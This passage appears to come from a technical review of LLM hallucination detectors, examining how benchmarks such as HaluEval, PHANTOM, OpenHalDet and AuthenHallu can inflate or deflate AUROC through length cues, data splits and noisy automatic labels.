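PHANTOM repeats the same question and answer with contexts of different lengths, so all copies also need to stay in the same part of the train-test split. A random split could put copies in both the training and test data, and an answer-only probe could then memorise the answer. A label shuffle wouldn't reveal this if it shuffled each copy's label separately, because the copies would then have conflicting labels. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests probes on other financial questions, kept all questions about a document in the same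 part of the split and found that splitting by question alone raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

They also trained a probe on the hidden states of a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B, which has no knowledge of language or finance. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on 800 questions by using surface features of the text. This control would be more informative for PHANTOM than the hash. If a probe on a random network came close to the answer-only score of 0.88, knowledge would not be needed to explain that score.

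Matching faithful and hallucinated answers by length would control for length as a cue. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four models on two question-answering datasets, and the AUROC of a length-only classifier fell to between 0.500 and 0.530. But at least half of PHANTOM's faithful answers are shorter than its shortest hallucinated one and would have no match, so the test would cover only the longer faithful answers.

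Given only the answer, Magata and Shimomura's probes did much worse on TruthfulQA, which has no source documents, than on PHANTOM. Adding the question brought modest but consistent gains. People wrote both the true and false answers in TruthfulQA, so the lower score is consistent with the idea that PHANTOM's answer-only score comes from how a model writes on instruction. But the two datasets also differ in subject and answer length. The gains from adding the question may not reflect knowledge, because TruthfulQA's false answers often repeat the question's premise, and a probe can detect this only if it has the question.

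### HaluEval without its sources

Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, for the HaluEval classifier in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They deleted the source only at test time and did not test the answer alone.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the best rule that uses only an answer's length. For questions, this rule flags every answer longer than 27 characters.

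| Part of HaluEval | F1 with source | F1 without source | Accuracy of length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 93% |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 | 67% |
| All | 0.91 | 0.82 | n/a |

Because half of the answers are false, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. The 0.73 on summaries is only slightly better than that. The 0.96 with the source is doubtful, since Chundru and Biswas also report an accuracy of 0.94, and on balanced data that limits F1 to at most about 0.94. Even from 0.94, the drop to 0.73 is large.

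They conclude that the model performs genuine entailment reasoning rather than exploiting surface patterns. The results on summaries do show that the model depends on the source, but it might only be measuring how many words the summary shares with the document. On questions, removing the source hardly changed the score, which gives no evidence of entailment reasoning.

A test on other data also counts against their conclusion. On SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with evidence, the detector had an AUROC of 0.515 and flagged nearly every claim. A model that had learned to compare claims with evidence should have kept some of that ability even when the technical vocabulary was unfamiliar. The score is imprecise, though, because the test had only 106 examples.

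This uncertainty matters when researchers use a detector to measure progress. Chundru and Biswas trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to prefer HaluEval's true answers to its false ones. Their detector flagged 85.5% of the model's responses before this training and 37.7% afterwards. The model may have become more accurate, or it may have learned to write shorter answers that the detector passes. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge that the detector and the training used the same data, but they don't report how long the responses were.

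### Separating knowledge from a cue

Chundru and Biswas suggest that implausible names and numbers explain the 0.96 on questions. If so, the detector is using background knowledge, which would also be useful outside the benchmark. But the length rule reaches 93%, so the length of ChatGPT's false answers could explain most of the score. The detector may also use both cues.

Reusing the same answers for different questions would separate the two explanations. For example, "U.S. Highway 70" is a false answer to the question about Zilpo Road but a true answer to some other question about a road, for which "U.S. Highway 60" would be false. If every answer in the test set appeared once as a true answer and once as a false one, any score based on the answer alone would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A detector given the question but not the source could do better only by using the relation between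 question and answer. The swapped answers should come from very similar questions, because otherwise the detector could succeed by noticing a change of subject.

A low score on this test would not completely rule out that the detector uses knowledge, because the swapped answers contain real names, while ChatGPT may have invented some of its own. A second test should therefore shorten ChatGPT's false answers to bare phrases, keeping their false content, and expand the true answers into sentences. A detector that detects implausible content should still flag the false answers, while one that relies on length should flag the true ones. A detector that uses both cues should do best when the false answers are also long, and worse when the cues conflict.

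On PHANTOM, knowledge is less likely to explain most of the answer-only score. At least a quarter of the faithful answers are one or two words long. An answer such as "$4.2 million" can't be true or false without a question, but its length alone marks it as faithful in this dataset. Knowledge could help with longer answers that name a company and a year, especially if the model saw the filing in training. Testing on filings published after the model's training ended would rule out that exposure.

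However, background knowledge can't fully replace the source. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that the supplied document can support a claim that is false. If a filing misstates a date and an answer repeats it, a detector that checks the answer against the correct date from background knowledge would flag it, even though it matches the filing.

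## Errors that models make without being asked to

Natural errors are the errors that a detector has to find in practice. Unlike the prompted fabrications in HaluEval and PHANTOM, they can't contain traces of an instruction to write something false. In three collections of natural errors and other unprompted claims, most AUROCs are between 0.5 and 0.8.

### OpenHalDet's tasks and models

For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had four open models answer questions from 17 datasets, and ran a fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, on seven of them. All the detectors scored the same answers. The tasks differ in what the answering model receives:

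| Input to the model | Datasets |
|---|---|
| A question only | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA |
| A question or instruction and a source document | SQuAD v2, HotpotQA, CoQA, HaluEval questions, RAGTruth, XSum (news summaries), Belebele (multilingual) |
| A problem to solve | GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic), TheoremQA (science), HumanEval and MBPP (code), xLAM (choosing a software tool) |

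Only the first row covers answers given without a source document. In the second, the model's probabilities and repeated answers depend on the document, so a detector that uses them benefits indirectly from the document. Errors in the third row are mostly failures of reasoning, not invented facts.

The next table gives each family's average AUROC over the 17 datasets, with its best detector in brackets.

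| Answering model | Text output | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 (0.69) | 0.66 (0.68) | 0.66 (0.75) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 (0.72) | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.69 (0.78) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 (0.62) | 0.65 (0.72) | 0.65 (0.76) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 (0.63) | 0.65 (0.71) | 0.66 (0.76) |

The families' averages are close, but the best hidden-state detectors are clearly ahead, and they are also the only ones that learned from labelled answers. Seven of the eight hidden-state methods used labels from the same dataset in some way, while the text and probability methods used none. The lead therefore reflects both access to hidden states and the use of labels. A classifier trained on the text of the same labelled answers would separate the two effects, but OpenHalDet doesn't include one.

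### Perplexity and stated confidence

Perplexity uses the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. For an answer with T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T)

where p₁ is the probability of the first token, and so on. A higher value means a less predictable answer, which the detector treats as more likely to be false. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

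A low probability can mean that the model was unsure of a fact, or only that it could have phrased the answer in many ways. Suppose one answer has nine tokens with probability 0.9 and a guessed name, a single token, with probability 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 1.38. Another answer states a well-known fact in slightly unusual words, and each of its ten tokens has probability 0.7. Its perplexity is 1.43, so the detector ranks it as more suspicious than the guess. On Qwen3-8B's answers, perplexity scored an average of 0.65 as a detector over the 17 datasets.

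A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. Li and colleagues showed each model its own answer, asked for its confidence between 0 and 1, and used one minus that number as the score. This method averaged only 0.58 to 0.64 across the four models, and they conclude that self-reported confidence matches truthfulness poorly.

That conclusion depends on how the model is asked. In a second method, self-evaluation, the model judged the same answer correct or incorrect, and the detector used the probability the model gave to that verdict. This method averaged 0.67 to 0.72. The models may have repeated the same few stated confidence values, which would produce many ties, whereas a probability can differ slightly for every answer.

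Both methods also work with a different model as the judge, because they need only the question and answer. Perplexity is harder to use this way, because another model's probabilities measure how predictable the text is to that model, not the confidence of the model that wrote it.

### Agreement between repeated answers

In OpenHalDet's NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, a classifier takes each newly sampled answer as the premise and a sentence of the original answer as the hypothesis. The detector averages each sentence's probability of contradiction over the new answers, then uses the highest average as the original answer's score.

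Suppose the original answer is "U.S. Highway 70". Three of five new answers name Highway 60, each with a contradiction probability of 0.9, and two repeat Highway 70, each with a probability of 0.1. The score is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 5, or 0.58. If all five repeated Highway 70, the score would be 0.1.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It first groups the samples, putting two answers together if each entails the other. "US 60" and "U.S. Highway 60" should therefore count as one meaning. It then computes

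semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of samples with a given meaning, and the sum runs over all meanings. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If ten samples divide into seven for Highway 60, two for Highway 70 and one for Highway 64, the entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have the maximum of 2.30.

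OpenHalDet computes semantic entropy from five samples, weighting each by its probability instead of counting them equally. This can distort the entropy for long answers, whose total probabilities differ enormously. If two contradictory answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the entropy is almost 0 despite the disagreement. Li and colleagues seem to use such totals, which could explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.52 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GSM8K, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.83 with the same samples. The low semantic entropy scores in this benchmark may be due more to the weighting than to the method itself.

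### Errors that recur in every sample

Like SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy misses repeated errors, because ten answers of "Highway 70" have an entropy of 0, and so do ten answers of "Highway 60".

This limits the AUROC. Suppose a share s of a model's errors recur in every sample. They get the lowest possible entropy, so at best they tie with the correct answers. Even if the detector ranks all the other errors perfectly,

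highest possible AUROC = 1 − s ÷ 2

If 30% of errors recur in every sample, entropy can't score above 0.85, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

Results on two of OpenHalDet's datasets suggest that detectors do much worse when a model's errors recur. A model that doesn't know the answer to a TriviaQA question has to guess, but it may have learned TruthfulQA's misconceptions as firmly as facts. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on TruthfulQA, while perplexity fell further, from 0.91 to 0.62. With each of the other three models, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.83 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.66 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Recurring errors could explain these gaps, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

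### Scores with and without a source document

The next table shows average results separately for tasks with and without a source. It leaves out HotpotQA because Qwen3-8B's scores on that task are based on very few answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, no source | Llama-3.1-8B, source | Qwen3-8B, no source | Qwen3-8B, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
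| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

These detectors did not find errors more easily when the model worked from a source document. One possible reason is that most of them never compare the answer with the document. A model that misreads a passage may misread it the same way each time, so its samples agree. The tasks also differ, since summaries are longer than trivia answers and harder to judge as right or wrong.

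Small differences in these results mean little. None of the more than 1,000 AUROCs in OpenHalDet is below 0.5, although several detectors were close to chance and some test sets were tiny. A few scores should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, so Li and colleagues may have reversed those. They tested on a fifth of each dataset, which is about 33 answers for HumanEval's 164 problems. The published scores for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with 23 answers of one kind and 10 of the other. With a test set that small, the AUROC of a detector that guesses would differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. If every score below 0.5 were reversed, that detector would average about 0.59.

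LN-Entropy, one of the probability methods, also seems to have failed to run as intended on Qwen3-8B. It should measure uncertainty over repeated samples, but its score equals perplexity's on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the samples' token probabilities are missing, the method uses those of the original answer instead, which probably happened here. The average for probability methods on this model therefore counts perplexity nearly twice.

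### Wrong labels from an automatic judge

GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers in OpenHalDet. It was given the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones, and was instructed to mark an answer correct if it matched an acceptable answer, and hallucinated if it matched a known wrong one or introduced fabricated facts. These rules conflict for the answer "U.S. Highway 60, which opened in 1802", which matches the right answer but adds an invented date.

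Labeling errors probably affect some tasks more than others. For code, GPT-4o-mini read the program and compared it with a reference solution, although HumanEval and MBPP have tests that Li and colleagues could have run. For XSum, it compared a one-sentence summary with a reference summary, so a faithful summary that selects different facts may look wrong. No detector reached an AUROC above 0.70 on XSum with any of the four models, and poor labels could be part of the reason.

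The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate if they are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let a be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and b the share labelled correct that are really hallucinated. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 10%, a perfect detector scores 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74.

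Even an accurate judge can greatly lower a detector's measured score when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the judge mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of hallucinated ones. If half of all answers are hallucinated, a perfect detector scores 0.95. If only 10% are hallucinated, then out of 1,000 answers the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 hallucinated ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 correct ones. Almost a third of the flagged answers are mislabelled, and a perfect detector scores only 0.84.

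Wrong labels can also raise a detector's measured performance. If a judge tends to reject true answers that are worded unusually, perplexity will appear to detect errors when it is only detecting unusual wording. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the labelling mistakes are correlated with the detector's scores.

Yang and colleagues found a score of 0.538 for perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Li and colleagues report 0.91 for the same model and dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The two groups may also have used different prompts and answer lengths, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. The gap is slightly larger than the one between the best and worst detectors on TriviaQA in OpenHalDet, which scored 0.92 and 0.56.

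Having people label a random sample of each dataset would give estimates of a and b. Li and colleagues describe their labels as consistent and scalable, not as a final judgement certified by people.

### Errors in real conversations

OpenHalDet's questions come from existing datasets and may differ from what users ask. Ren and colleagues built AuthenHallu from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, removed unsafe ones, and left out groups of conversations mainly about writing stories or code. They then grouped the rest by topic and chose the most typical conversations in each group. AuthenHallu has 400 conversations, with 800 answers from 25 models.

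Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and numbers and for questions about dates and times.

Of these answers, 157 conflict with facts. Another 85 conflict with the user's request, such as a reply that describes amphetamine when the user asked how to make it, and 9 contradict themselves or the conversation. More than a third of the answers that a detector should flag may therefore contain no false claim about the world.

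Ren and colleagues gave six open models each question and answer and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. The models had no source document and no training for the task, so this is zero-context detection. They gave yes-or-no verdicts. Such verdicts also have an AUROC, equal to (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2, which follows from the published figures:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC of the verdicts |
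|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63% | 65% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 49% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 46% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The best F1, 63.91%, can't be compared directly with OpenHalDet's AUROCs, although the numbers are similar. Chance level for AUROC is always 0.5, while the baseline for F1 depends on the class balance. A detector that flagged every AuthenHallu answer would have a precision of 31.4%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 48%. That is higher than Mistral-7B's F1, even though flagging everything, unlike Mistral's verdicts, gives no information about which answers are hallucinated.

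F1 also changes with the share of answers that are hallucinated, even for the same detector. Qwen-3-32B caught 65% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 17% of the other answers. At those rates, its F1 would be 0.71 if half of the answers were hallucinated and 0.26 if 5% were. The AUROC of its verdicts would be 0.74 in both cases.

Ren and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable enough for real use, and a judge that misses 35% of hallucinations would indeed be a poor safeguard in medicine or law. But the annotators also disagreed with one another. On the 200 conversations that all three labelled, the average F1 between two annotators was 0.74, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59. Part of the distance between 0.64 and a perfect score therefore reflects debatable labels. (One annotator alone labelled the other 200 conversations.)

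Majority votes among three or five of the models did no better than Qwen-3-32B alone. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so voting often fails to correct them. Showing a judge the earlier part of the conversation raised Qwen-3-32B's F1 slightly, to 0.643, but lowered the F1 of the other five models.

### Checking claims against a model's own knowledge

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 18 methods that score a single claim without the question that led to it. Their own method, INTRA, is a probe that combines several layers of a model that reads the claim. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, it works in four steps:

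1. The model reads the claim as if it were its own reply to the instruction "Generate true statement".
2. In each of the middle layers, from 11 to 22, INTRA averages the hidden states of the claim's tokens, with learned weights that let some tokens count more than others.
3. A linear classifier turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true.
4. A regression puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and combines them into one score.

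INTRA learned its weights only from PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and a larger Llama model rewrote each question and answer as a statement, such as "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis". The test set shares no subjects or question templates with the training set. The other eight datasets test how well the method transfers.

The table compares INTRA with three methods that need no training. Sequence probability is the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives to the whole claim. The last two columns show the results when Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, judged the claim directly.

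| Source of the claims | INTRA | Sequence probability | Llama-3.1-8B asked | GPT-4.1 asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.893 | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| Long answers on obscure subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.735 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.818 |
| Long answers on popular subjects, Mistral-7B | 0.664 | 0.699 | 0.728 | 0.870 |
| Common Claims, GPT-3 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.803 |
| Cities, template | 0.990 | 0.958 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
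| Companies, template | 0.930 | 0.749 | 0.895 | 0.923 |
| CounterFact, template | 0.791 | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.908 |
| AVeriTeC, people | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.629 | 0.767 |
| X-Fact, people, 25 languages | 0.571 | 0.535 | 0.519 | 0.628 |

INTRA's average of 0.777 was the highest among methods that used Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval, and Vazhentsev and colleagues emphasise how well it generalises. But five of the nine datasets consist of template sentences or human-written claims rather than models' errors. On the three sets of model-written claims that INTRA had not trained on, it averaged 0.716, below the 0.736 from asking Llama-3.1-8B directly. INTRA's main advantage on natural errors outside its training data was speed, as it took about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 for the direct question.

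Template claims were often much easier to classify. Most methods scored above 0.8 on claims about cities such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", which concerns a single well-known fact. One earlier probe, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of true and false claims, scored 0.999 on the Cities dataset but only 0.563 on the long answers about obscure subjects. That probe was introduced with the Cities data, and Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted their methods to these familiar datasets.

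INTRA's score also drops sharply, from 0.893 on PopQA to 0.664 on the answers about popular subjects, possibly because many PopQA subjects are obscure and Llama-3.1-8B was usually wrong about them. A probe could do well on PopQA by detecting unfamiliar names, but that would help little when every subject is well known.

Results by popularity give some evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and INTRA performed best in every group. It must therefore use more than the difference between famous and obscure subjects, although popularity still varies within each group. Sequence probability worked better as subjects became more popular and failed on the least popular ones. If a model's training data contains little about a person, the model may assign equally low probabilities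 to true and false claims about them.

Giving Llama-3.1-8B five search results for each claim raised its AUROC from 0.519 to 0.733 on X-Fact and from 0.629 to 0.744 on AVeriTeC, but did not help on any of the four sets of model-written claims. On the long answers about obscure subjects, its AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.710. GPT-4.1 reached 0.818 there without searching, so the errors were detectable. The search results may have lacked the relevant fact, or the small model may have used them badly.

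These scores also cover only claims that someone has already extracted in checkable form. Vazhentsev and colleagues removed statements that don't identify their subject, such as "He rose to international fame". These made up 55% of the claims from answers about popular subjects and 21% of those from answers about obscure ones. A deployed detector would have to rewrite such sentences or leave them unchecked.

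### Larger writers and larger judges

The models that generated the text in OpenHalDet have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and AuthenHallu's answers date from 2023. The strongest judge in these three tests is GPT-4.1, from 2025, so the figures don't cover the frontier models of 2026.

A larger judge should do better, because it stores more facts. On the three sets of model-written claims, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.83 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.74. But larger judges don't always do better. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than the smaller Qwen-3-32B on AuthenHallu.

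Errors from larger models may be harder to detect. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.72 on Llama-3.3-70B's, while perplexity's score as a detector fell from 0.91 to 0.79. A model with more factual knowledge makes fewer wild guesses, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones it repeats with confidence. This evidence is weak, because the two models differ in more than size and perplexity's score rose slightly on TruthfulQA. If the pattern holds, detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty will lose accuracy as models improve, and the judge will need to be right about facts that the writing model gets wrong.
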